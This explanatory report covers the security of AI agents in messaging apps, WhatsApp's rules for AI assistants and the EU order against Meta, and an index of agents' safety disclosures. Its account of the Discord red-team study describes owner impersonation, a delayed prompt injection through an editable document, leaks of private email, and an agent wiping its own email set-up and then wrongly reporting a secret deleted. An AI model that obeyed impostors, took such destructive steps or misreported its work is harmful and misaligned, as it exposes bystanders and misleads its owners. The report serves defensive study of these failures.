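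Yue called it a "rookie mistake". PC Gamer reports that another X user told her that sending the word "stop" alone would have aborted the task. Her screenshots show that she sent "do not do that" and several phrases containing "stop", but never the word by itself. If the reply was right, OpenClaw's stop command worked only for someone who knew the exact wording and remembered it in a panic.

Yue's approval rule was an instruction in a chat, and it disappeared when the software shortened the chat. A check outside the model, such as Meta's Sentinel, does not depend on what remains in the model's context. Yue's agent later apologised and reported that it had saved the rule to its memory as a hard requirement. A saved rule is less easily lost than an instruction in a long chat, but an OpenClaw agent can edit its own memory.

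### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage and helped it set up a ProtonMail email account. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could change any of their own instruction files.

The agents operated on two private Discord servers, which are group spaces with separate channels for different conversations. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn were on a server run by a researcher called Chris and used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira were on a server run by another researcher, Andy, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An agent's owner was the person who set it up and controlled its permissions. Everyone else was a "non-owner", and the team invited non-owners to break the agents in any way they could think of.

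The agents were only partly independent. People started most of their actions, and scheduled jobs often failed to run until the team upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February.

Shapira and colleagues describe sixteen case studies, although their abstract gives the total as eleven and one line of the text gives it as ten. The first eleven are mostly failures, but in the ninth, one agent teaches another to download research papers. The last five are attacks that did not work. The total on the project's home page, by Bau Lab (2026), is sixteen.

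These numbers are not failure rates. The researchers wanted to find out whether certain failures could happen at all, which takes only one example, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The cases also cannot show whether Claude is safer than Kimi. The agents running on Kimi had most of the worst failures, but the researchers tested one of them, Ash, more than any other agent. The study therefore doesn't help set a pass threshold, but it gives testers a good idea of what to try.

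### Mistaking an impostor for the owner

In one case, a non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because Discord gives every account a permanent ID number, and the non-owner's had not changed.

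The same person then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the impostor as its owner based on the name and the tone of the messages. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of dealings with people. The impostor was also able to rename Ash and reassign administrative access.

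Discord's permanent ID would have exposed the impostor in the private channel too, but nothing forced Ash to check it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, which would help but still leave the check to the model. It would be safer for ordinary software to compare the ID before the model sees the message. OpenClaw has such controls. Its *Security* explains that, by default, most of its chat connections answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. *Security* also classes recognising Discord users by name as a dangerous setting.

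These controls have had flaws too. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 35 published notices of security flaws in the code that connects OpenClaw to 15 messaging and calling services, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. In 13 of these cases, an outsider could get past the list of approved senders because the software relied on identity details that people can change.

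Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. A tester who stopped after the first few refusals would have given Ash a passing grade.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same impersonation to give Ash a fabricated warning that a named man was trying to harm people, and told it to spread the word. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking about the message. If the man had been real, he would have been a bystander falsely accused by an account that the recipients had some reason to trust.

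### Private emails for anyone who asked

Non-owners who did not pretend to be an owner also got Doug and Mira to carry out most of the tasks they requested, such as listing, creating and transferring files, as long as these did not look harmful. It did not seem to matter that the tasks were of no use to Andy, who was paying for the computing.

Ash disclosed more information. A researcher who was not its owner said that time was short and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash produced 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, with senders' addresses and subject lines. When the researcher also asked for the text, Ash supplied nine emails between other people.

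For a more careful test of Jarvis, the team invented an owner, Danny, and planted emails containing his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in the mailbox. A non-owner then told Jarvis he was working with Danny on an urgent project. Jarvis refused when he asked directly for the Social Security number, but when he asked for the emails, it returned them in full, including the number. It also listed other emails, including one with a personal secret about someone other than Danny.

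Jarvis seems to have reacted to the request's wording rather than to what the answer would reveal. Software that scanned outgoing messages for Social Security numbers would have caught this leak however the request was worded. It would be much less effective at protecting secrets told in ordinary words, such as a friend's account of a divorce, which are common in chats.

Ash also had trouble keeping track of who could see what. A researcher had emailed it a made-up password to keep secret. Ash said it would "reply silently via email only", but it also posted its reply in a Discord channel that others could read, which revealed that there was a secret. The researcher then pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it offered to reset its whole email set-up, asked for confirmation and went ahead. This cut Ash off from its mailbox, and Chris had to reinstall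 the software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email on ProtonMail's website. An agent's report that it has deleted something is therefore poor evidence, and a tester would have to check the mailbox.

### Agents that write to each other

On a shared server, agents read one another's messages as well as people's. A researcher who owned neither Ash nor Flux told both agents to answer whatever the other posted and add a follow-up question. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models process. That is perhaps 45,000 words, so the bill was small, but nobody had set an end point and the researcher was not paying for the exchange.

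In a more serious case, a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the non-owner could still edit it. Instructions later added to the document covered how Ash should behave on special days and which members it should ban. Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing several people from the server, including researchers. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. This was a delayed prompt injection, since the harmful text was added long after Ash had accepted the document.

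Agents can pass on warnings in the same way. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Mira did it and Doug refused. Later, after Andy reminded them only to check their email, both posted summaries of their day in a shared channel. Without being asked, Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was using the same pattern of requests on both of them to probe their file systems. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests from that person and asked Andy for guidance.

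However, agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right. In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be the real Andy and saying that a thief controlled Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking Andy's Discord account. Each then treated the other's verdict as support for its own, though both had relied on the same account. If the story had been true, the thief would have answered their questions, and the agents would have locked out their owner and kept obeying the thief.

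### Attacks the agents resisted

Ash decoded the instructions hidden in a fake system announcement and refused to pass it on to other agents. It also ignored commands placed in an image and text made to look like an administrator's override, and it kept refusing through more than 14 variations. In a separate test, an agent would not forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher called the request a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had given a stranger Danny's bank details, refused to change the account number in the stored email when the same stranger claimed it was wrong.

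In these cases the agents handled requests that resembled well-known attacks better than ordinary-sounding requests from people who had no right to make them. This matters for consumer messaging, where a stranger's most natural approach is a polite message with a plausible reason. But the pattern comes from a handful of conversations, and Shapira and colleagues caution that a failed attack may succeed on another attempt.

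### Who may instruct an agent in a group chat

OpenClaw's developers would not be surprised by much of this. They wrote the software as a personal assistant, assuming that the owner trusts everyone who can write to it. In their security guidance, they warn that if several people can message an agent that has tools, "each of them can steer that same permission set". If an agent can read Ben's email and answers eight people in a group, all eight in effect have a way into his email.

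In a later web version of their study, Shapira and colleagues concede that they did not follow this guidance. They let people the owners had no reason to trust talk directly to the agents, and call the result a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system". OpenClaw's developers could fairly say that the researchers used the product in a way its instructions rule out. When a report assumes that hostile users share one agent, the project usually closes it without action.

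This is a good defence of the software's design, but a weaker one of how people are likely to use it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) points out that agents meant for one person do end up in group channels, serve several users or read messages not addressed to them. The assumption of a single trusted operator then becomes much less safe. OpenClaw makes some of this more likely by connecting to apps that people use for group conversations. Its developers have since widened their wording in OpenClaw's *Security trust model* to support either one operator or a team whose members trust each other, and they tell anyone whose users trust each other less to run a separate gateway for each group.

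Families and friends rarely trust each other so completely. Suppose Ben adds his agent to a chat with Ana and six others to plan a holiday. He trusts them all to choose a hotel, but he has not agreed to let any of them search his inbox. He could run separate gateways for the holiday and his private affairs, but few people would go to that trouble for a week's trip.

Ben could also set the agent to take orders only from him. OpenClaw allows this, but by default the agent still receives quoted messages and earlier parts of the thread, whoever wrote them, so Ana's messages can influence what it does even though she cannot give it commands. Ben can filter out other people's messages, but then the agent will not know that Ana is free only in June and will be of little use for planning the trip.

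Obeying only the owner would also be unfair to bystanders. Ash had published six researchers' names without asking, and one researcher complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected this and every later offer until Ash had deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. Chris then told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it could kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash stayed. An agent that listened only to Chris would have avoided the escalation, but it would also have ignored a reasonable request to remove a name.

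So a group member may need the right to correct or remove information about themselves without gaining power over the owner's files. Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a reliable record of whom they serve, whom their actions affect and what they owe to each. Without one, the agents in the study tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful.

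The researchers and OpenClaw's developers largely agree on what causes the failures. The developers write that most amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They advise owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then what it may touch, and to assume that people can manipulate the model. Shapira and colleagues think better engineering will fix some of the failures, but not prompt injection, which they regard as built into how language models work. The two groups differ more over who has to deal with the risk. OpenClaw's developers leave it to the owner, who must read the guidance and configure the agent correctly. Futurism cites a count by the security firm Gen Threat Labs of more than 18,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to attack from the internet, which suggests that many owners don't do this.

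### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the Discord experiment with newer models, so it is unclear how many of the failures were specific to Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers have since tested parts of the problem in more controlled ways.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (April 2026) tested leading models with simulated users who had conflicting aims and different levels of authority. The models failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted, and they committed more privacy violations as conversations went on. Giving the models a written policy or filtering the requests had mixed effects. Real groups have habits and histories that a simulation leaves out, but the results suggest that agents' trouble with serving several users is not limited to OpenClaw or to one laboratory's Discord servers.

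*CoSec*, published in September 2026, is a benchmark for the security of agents in communities. It covers OpenClaw and other systems. Its tests include false claims that the owner has given permission, impersonation of an owner or manager, and requests for a "safe" summary that still identifies someone. Several of these resemble the tactics that worked on Ash and Jarvis. Researchers can rerun the fixed set of tests on each new model and count the failures, which they could not do with the open-ended Discord study.

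*Approve What, Exactly?* (October 2026) turns six of the Discord study's cases into scripts for testing a system that asks a person to approve an agent's actions. The cases include the email reset, the forwarded private data, the impersonated owner and the editable constitution. Each script starts with an agent that somebody has already manipulated and reproduces the actions it took. The scripts can therefore show whether an approval step would have stopped the harm, but not whether a newer model would have fallen for the manipulation.

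## Who may put an agent on WhatsApp, and on what terms

Nobody has to pass *CoSec*, or any test like it, before connecting an agent to a messaging app. The company that runs the app controls access and could require such a test, so platform rules are the closest thing messaging agents have to a safety standard. WhatsApp's rules have caused the biggest dispute. Meta changed them twice in five months, first to exclude rival AI assistants and then to charge them. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Meta to restore the old terms.

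### The ban of October 2025

Outside companies reach WhatsApp users through the Business Platform. A travel agency can use it to answer a customer's question about a booking, and OpenAI used it to let people message ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that the platform's original terms placed no limit on general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which will attempt almost any request instead of serving one company's customers.

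On 15 October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to bar AI providers from the platform when AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer, as quoted in PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*. A travel agent could still use a language model to answer customers, because its business was selling holidays, but OpenAI could not keep ChatGPT there, because the assistant was the product. The ban applied to new providers immediately, while existing ones had until 15 January 2026.

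On that date, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity lost access, and Meta AI became the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. The ban also covered small companies. *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp* lists those that complained to the Commission: the Californian maker of the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik, and a Spanish rival.

Meta said it designed the interface for companies to talk to their customers, not to distribute standalone assistants, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*. Meta later told the Commission that technical pressures justified the exclusion, presumably meaning the load that long conversations with an assistant put on its systems.

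Neither reason concerns whether an assistant is safe to use, and the ban did not sort agents by risk. It excluded general assistants however carefully they had been tested, but allowed a travel agent's bot even if a stranger could trick it into revealing other people's bookings. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, said that Meta "gave no convincing justification" for its changes (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the full decision and lists three arguments that the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the later fee restored their access. None of the three concerns safety, although the one-paragraph summary could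 have left out a lesser argument.

### From a ban to a fee

Competition authorities responded to the new policy within weeks. Italy's authority acted first, widening an existing investigation into Meta AI on 25 November 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). It later imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December and at first left Italy to the Italian authority. In January, Brazil's authority suspended the policy there and set fines of 250,000 reais a day.

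On 9 February 2026, the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, a formal notice of the rules a company appears to have broken, and warned that it intended to impose interim measures. Meta replied on 2 March. Two days later it lifted the ban but began charging AI providers for access. According to Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform*, prices stay the same for all other businesses.

The way Meta charged mattered as well as the amount. Ferrari and Crofts (2026) report in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* that Poke's maker said it was open to "reasonable" charges but preferred a price per user to a price per message. A holidaymaker might send a travel agent five messages a year, while someone who relies on an assistant might send it thirty a day. A fee per message therefore costs an assistant's maker the most for the people who find it most useful.

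On 15 April, the Commission concluded that the fee had, in practice, the same effect as the ban. It sent Meta supplementary objections and extended its case to Italy. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta offered a month of free access in May. *Meta gets EU interim injunction to keep WhatsApp open for AI bots* (Crofts, 2026) notes that Meta had also paused the rollout of its new policy. The Commission still issued the interim order.

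### The order of 9 June 2026

The Commission gave Meta five working days to readmit rival assistants, free of charge, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

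The Commission can impose interim measures without establishing that Meta has broken the law. It needs only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm to competition. It found that Meta had apparently dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area through WhatsApp since at least January 2023, and had apparently abused that position by closing an interface it had built for other companies and opened to them.

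Meta's legal position is weaker because it had once let the assistants in. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, explains that when a dominant company refuses access for the first time, a regulator generally has to show that competitors cannot do without that access. The regulator can meet this test more easily when the company withdraws access it had already granted. Ribera argued that the case was urgent because the market might tip towards Meta before the investigation ended, and a ruling for its rivals would then come too late to help them.

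Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta's objection is partly fair, since OpenAI hardly needs a subsidy. But Ribera also had a fair point in replying that the Commission asked Meta only to resume what it had done voluntarily until January.

Poke's maker said on 11 June that its assistant would be available again on WhatsApp in Europe. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* that ChatGPT was back too, and that OpenAI was also launching it on Viber and the Korean messenger Kakao. Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, say the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August. In 2001, according to Steptoe, the court suspended interim measures against a data company, IMS Health, within a few months because it doubted the Commission's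 legal reasoning. Public reports show no ruling yet on Meta's appeal, and the order was still in force when the Commission published its full text on 20 October.

The order restored terms that had placed no restrictions on AI assistants and therefore included no safety conditions specific to them. Competition officials had no reason to add any, because they were investigating who could reach WhatsApp's users, not what the assistants did there. But Meta now has to keep the old terms, so it seems to have little room to introduce a safety requirement for assistants in Europe while the case continues, unless the Commission agrees.

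### What the business terms ask for

WhatsApp's business terms require a company to create a WhatsApp business account and, to use the programming interface, to link that account to a Meta Business Manager account. These steps let Meta contact the company or cut it off if its agent misbehaves, but they do not include a test of the agent.

The Business Platform places one technical limit on agents. A business can send ordinary "service" messages only in response to a user, during a 24-hour window, so an assistant cannot use one to start a conversation unprompted a week later. Much of what alarmed Muse's testers came in unprompted messages.

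Meta is more cautious about its own Business Agent, an AI customer service product that it launched worldwide in June 2026. According to Meta's overview, businesses in finance, government, health, alcohol, gambling, over-the-counter drugs and matrimony services cannot use it, and Meta provides a tool for sending the agent test messages before it goes live. Excluding whole sectors is a crude safety rule, but a sensible one if a wrong answer from a clinic can do more harm than one from a florist. The exclusion does not cover third-party agents on the same platform.

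### Agents that users connect themselves

The Business Platform suits a company that offers one assistant to many people. It is much less convenient for someone who runs an OpenClaw agent at home and wants to instruct it from a phone. 9to5Mac reports that people who set up WhatsApp bots to talk to their own agents found that this could get their accounts banned, and that Telegram welcomed such agents and became one of the main places to use them.

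WhatsApp began testing an official way to connect third-party agents in September 2026. *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents* (2026), from WABetaInfo, a site that examines test versions of the app, describes the set-up. In the settings, the user gives the agent a name and optionally a photo, and receives an API key, a long code that identifies the connection. The user then pastes the key into the service that hosts the agent, and a new chat connects the user to the agent. Each account can have up to five agents, which can be simple bots without AI.

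WhatsApp lets each of these agents read only what the user writes or shares in its own chat, with no access to other chats, contacts or media. Users cannot add an agent to a group. If they remove it, WhatsApp disconnects it at once but keeps the old messages visible.

Chats with third-party agents are not end-to-end encrypted. KNTS reports in *WhatsApp may let users connect up to five third-party AI agents* that, according to WhatsApp's Help Center, this is because a Meta service manages the conversation for the agent's developer, who can read the messages. In the iPhone version, users also cannot turn on disappearing messages in these chats.

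WABetaInfo's walk-through gives no sign that Meta examines an agent before it connects. WhatsApp creates the key before it knows where the user will paste it, so there is no obvious point for a safety test. Meta might run checks that users don't see, such as monitoring for spam, but the published safeguards are the limits on access and a warning that an AI's answers may be inaccurate. The user also makes up the agent's name, which WhatsApp doesn't verify. A fraudster could persuade someone to create an agent called "Bank support" and hand over the key, which WABetaInfo warns gives full control over the agent.

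The limits on access are still worth having because an agent in one of these chats cannot read Ana's messages to Ben, and a stranger cannot attack the agent by sending Ben a WhatsApp message. On Discord, by contrast, the researchers could talk to Ash and the other agents directly.

But the limits protect the rest of WhatsApp much better than they protect the user outside it. The service that hosts an agent may already give it access to email, files and a web browser, and WhatsApp doesn't control that access. If Summer Yue had connected her OpenClaw agent in this way, it could still have deleted her emails. A prompt injection could still reach the agent through its other services, and the agent could report back to its user in an ordinary chat.

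Few people can use the feature so far. WhatsApp first offered it to some testers of its Android app. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents on iOS* (2026) reported on 22 September that very few iPhone testers, in certain countries, had it too. WhatsApp had not said when everyone would get it.

### Telegram, Discord and LINE

Other platforms also set their own terms for developers. Anyone with a Telegram account can create a bot in a few minutes by messaging BotFather, Telegram's bot for this purpose. Discord makes it just as easy to start but adds requirements as the bot spreads. LINE, Japan's leading messaging app, lets businesses and individuals open an "official account" and connect software to it, and offers a badge to those that pass its screening. The table compares the main requirements, which for Discord and LINE are as of 2025.

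| | WhatsApp Business Platform | Telegram | Discord | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's identity | Business account linked to a Meta Business Manager account | Telegram account | Identity check before a bot can join more than 100 servers | LINE account; screening is optional |
| Message data | Maker receives messages sent to its account | In groups, only commands and replies by default; makers may collect only what the service needs | Larger bots need approval to read message text; no AI training on it without permission | Maker receives messages sent to its account and to groups it joins |
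| Disclosure | Account appears as a business | Bot label; a standard privacy policy applies if the maker has none | App label; maker must publish a privacy policy | Badge colour shows whether LINE has screened the account |
| Review before launch | Of the business account | None | None for small bots | None for unscreened accounts |

All four companies can suspend an account or cut off a developer that breaks the rules, and they differ less on this than on anything else compared here. Removal is also the weakest protection for the first people an agent harms, because it happens only after the harm and cannot, for example, undo the leak of a private conversation.

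Discord's rules come closest to matching scrutiny to risk. Once a bot reaches many servers, its developer must prove their identity and explain why the bot needs to read people's messages. A platform could extend this system to safety, for instance by requiring test results before an agent passes a certain number of users. But a size threshold misses small deployments, where people may trust one another more and the agent may have deeper access. The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, were far below Discord's limit.

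The four companies mostly ask who made an agent and what happens to the data. None sets a pass threshold for resisting prompt injection or requires an agent to check with its user before spending money. An agent could meet every requirement in the table and still obey anyone who changes their display name to match its owner's.

### Whether a platform could impose a safety standard

Meta could try to fill the gap in shared safety standards through WhatsApp's terms. It would not need a new law or an international committee, and it could enforce its decision by revoking a developer's access key. Developers would have a strong reason to comply, since WhatsApp has more than 2 billion users. A standards body with no control over access would find it much harder to get their attention.

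Meta would have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging competitors to Meta AI and Muse, which it offers inside the same app. After October 2025, Poke's maker seems to have little reason to trust Meta to decide whether Poke is safe. Meta could fail a rival for a fault it tolerates in its own product. It could also learn a lot about that rival's unreleased features by testing them.

In 1991, the European court that is now the General Court rejected a similar safety argument from Hilti, a maker of nail guns. Hilti had defended its treatment of companies that sold rival nails by claiming that their nails were unsafe in its guns. The court held that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative against products it considers dangerous when public authorities exist to enforce safety laws. Meta could answer that nobody has yet defined a safe messaging agent, so it cannot just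 report an unsafe one and leave the matter to the authorities. That argument is stronger than Hilti's, but the lack of a definition also makes it harder to tell whether a safety rule is meant to protect users or to keep out rivals.

A more recent judgment gives platforms more grounds to refuse. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that a dominant company can justify refusing if connecting the app would compromise the platform's security or integrity. That exception would probably cover an agent that flooded WhatsApp with malicious messages. It would less clearly cover an agent that books the wrong hotel or deletes its own user's emails, because WhatsApp itself would keep working normally.

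On 16 July 2026, the Commission also told Google to give competing AI assistants equal access to features on Android devices, according to *Reaching tipping point* by the law firm Hausfeld. Google has until 1 August 2027 at the latest to carry out most of the measures. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes fixed duties on the largest platforms, whereas it pursued WhatsApp under ordinary competition law. Steptoe explains that none of the Act's duties properly fitted the WhatsApp case. For example, the duty to open a messaging service benefits rival messaging services, not AI assistants.

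For Android, the Act lets Google take measures to protect the integrity of the operating system, but only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and Google can justify them. The Signal tests showed why such measures matter for messaging. If several assistants gain the same powers as Google's Gemini, Google's safeguards will affect bystanders who have never heard of those assistants. Equal access is good for competition, but unless Google also improves its permission system, more agents will operate under weak permissions.

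Published safety conditions that applied equally to everyone, including Meta, would probably stand a much better chance with the Commission than the October ban. They would have to address a danger that Meta could demonstrate, and Meta AI and Muse would have to meet them on the same date as everyone else. Even then, the Commission would look at their effect. It treated the March fee as a ban because competitors could not afford it, and it could take the same view of a safety test that was too expensive for a small company or took a year to complete.

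A rule that applies to every company can still favor Meta. If Meta required every agent to run on a separate virtual computer for each user, its own agent, Muse, would already comply, while a company of ten people might have to rebuild its product. Meta could avoid much of this problem by requiring a result and letting each company choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require that an agent never reveal one user's messages to another, and have testers try to make it do so. An outside laboratory could run the same tests on Muse and Poke and publish both results.

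Meta could not easily introduce such conditions in Europe while the June order holds it to the old terms, but it has more freedom elsewhere. Steptoe expects the final decision in the EU case to depend on whether rival assistants need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive, and on whether losing it would eliminate effective competition. If the Commission cannot prove its case, Meta will be freer to set conditions for access there, whether or not they relate to safety.

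A platform may also be reluctant to set strict safety standards. Telegram gained users by accepting agents that WhatsApp banned, and a long safety test would have sent some of those agents elsewhere. Meta would face a harder choice, because if Muse failed such a test, Meta would have to remove it from WhatsApp or break its own rule.

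## What the makers of thirty agents disclose about safety

WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and LINE set no safety threshold that agents must pass, so people judging whether an agent is safe depend largely on what its maker publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected that information for thirty prominent agents and found that most developers publish little about safety. Only four agents, by a generous count, had a formal safety document of their own.

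### How the researchers chose and checked the agents

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 agents. For the second, Staufer's team, from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other institutions, chose fewer agents and recorded more about each. They started with 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work towards a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls on its own, and be able to change things on a computer as well as answer questions. The public had to be able to use it for many kinds of task without programming. It also had to attract wide interest, such as 10,000 online searches, or come from a developer worth at least $1 billion or included on one of several lists of leading AI companies.

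Twelve of the thirty agents are chat applications, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Five are browser agents, which click and type on web pages for the user, and thirteen are tools for automating business work.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, including its owner, its model, its tools and how a user can stop it. Eight fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), the risks the developer examined, its internal test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties and known incidents. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, which made the entries easier to compare, and a colleague reviewed the entries. The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents.

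In the AI Agent Index, "None found" means that no public information could be found, and "None" means that a feature was confirmed to be absent. For example, in the field on whether an agent identifies itself to people as AI, the entry for MiniMax Agent has "None", while the entry for Comet, a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity, has "None found".

On 12 December 2025, the team sent each company its draft entries and gave it until 11 January to correct them. About a quarter replied, but only four of the thirty made substantive comments. Companies can still send corrections through a form on the website.

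### What the thirty agents' makers had published

| Public information about the agent | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Safety document about the agent itself | 4 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Outside testing | 3 to 7 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Sandboxing | 9 |
| Whether it identifies itself as AI by default | 9 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Bug bounty or other way to report flaws | 18 |
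| A way to pause or stop it | 20 |
| Known incidents or security concerns | 8 |

The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries in the eight safety fields, or 56 percent. The share was 44 percent for chat agents, 60 percent for browser agents and 66 percent for business agents.

The range for outside testing reflects an inconsistency in the paper. Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside tests for 23 agents, which leaves seven, but they name only three that were tested: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Three seems too low, because their entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also cites an outside test.

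The 56 percent figure is also a rough measure. A developer can fill one of the "safety" fields by publishing a score for its agent's performance. MiniMax, a Chinese company, reported results on eight benchmarks for programming, tool use and search, while the researchers found no guardrails, safety tests or bug bounty for its agent. But a blank under "known incidents" may mean that nothing has gone wrong. Leaving that field out would lower the share only to 54 percent (113 of 210), even if all 22 agents without a known incident were counted as blanks.

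Incident counts are a poor measure of which agents are dangerous. Researchers look hardest at popular products, and an agent that nobody examines will have no recorded incidents. Security researchers and victims reveal incidents as well as developers, so the eight agents with known problems do not necessarily come from the eight most candid companies.

For messaging, the most important gap may be whether agents tell people that they are AI. The researchers found no stated default for 21 of the thirty. Developers of business products generally leave this to the customer. If Ben's agent answers Ana in his name, she may therefore be unable to tell from the developer's documents whether to expect a notice. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on websites, was the only one that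 signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a site could verify where they came from.

Developers were more open about how to stop an agent, but the researchers found no documented way to stop four that can run on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. A documented control may also be hard to use under pressure, as Summer Yue found when she tried to stop OpenClaw from deleting her emails.

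### Why a safety report on the model is not enough

According to Staufer and colleagues, four of the agents have their own safety documents, called system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A system card describes the risks a developer tested for and what it found. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI covered risks such as hallucinations, attempts to get round its rules, and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

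But the Claude Code entry cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model the agent can run on, and that card has a section on the misuse of agents. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers name only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not one of the thirty products listed on the AI Agent Index website, so on the strictest reading only ChatGPT Agent qualifies.

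This matters because the same model can be fairly safe in one agent and dangerous in another. Suppose Ben has two agents that run on the same model, one that can only draft replies and one that can read his whole inbox and send messages. A stranger's message contains a hidden instruction to forward Ben's bank statements, and it fools the model in both agents. The first agent writes a strange draft, which Ben deletes, while the second sends the statements. The model's score on a prompt injection test would be the same for both agents.

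The software around the model can also cause failures that a test of the model alone would miss, as when an agent lost Yue's instruction to wait or Ash accepted an impostor in a new Discord channel. To find them, a tester has to run the agent with its actual memory, tools and permissions.

Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the model. Often no single company could test the whole agent. HubSpot, for example, builds Breeze on OpenAI's models, and its business customers choose the agent's tasks and whether it needs approval to act. OpenAI cannot foresee all these uses, and HubSpot's customers have no way to inspect the model. If people reach such an agent through WhatsApp, Meta's rules and software also become part of the system.

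Reports on models still have some value, partly because almost all thirty agents use a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. A change in one model's resistance to prompt injection, for better or worse, could affect many agents at once. Some model tests also involve tools, such as the outside test of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code's entry. That test is better evidence than a test of conversation alone, though it leaves out the tools and permissions a particular user adds.

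### From answering to acting in one chat

Staufer and colleagues compared the agents' independence on a five-level scale from a 2025 paper by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. The scale is based on the role left to the user. The right-hand column shows how the scale applies to Ben's dinner with Ana.

| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Ben asks for a draft reply and sends it himself |
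| 2 | Collaborator | Ben picks a restaurant while the agent checks his calendar |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and arranges the dinner, asking Ben what he prefers |
| 4 | Approver | The agent arranges everything and turns to Ben only when it is stuck or needs his consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent arranges everything, and Ben can watch but not step in |

Chat agents mostly work at autonomy levels 1 to 3 and wait for the user's next message. Browser agents often reach levels 4 and 5, and some give the user no easy way to intervene until the task is finished. Business agents can also run at level 5 when an event such as a new email starts them. A higher level can make an agent more helpful because it asks the user fewer questions, but it also leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. The team found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy,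 though one might expect their developers to publish more about safety because of this risk.

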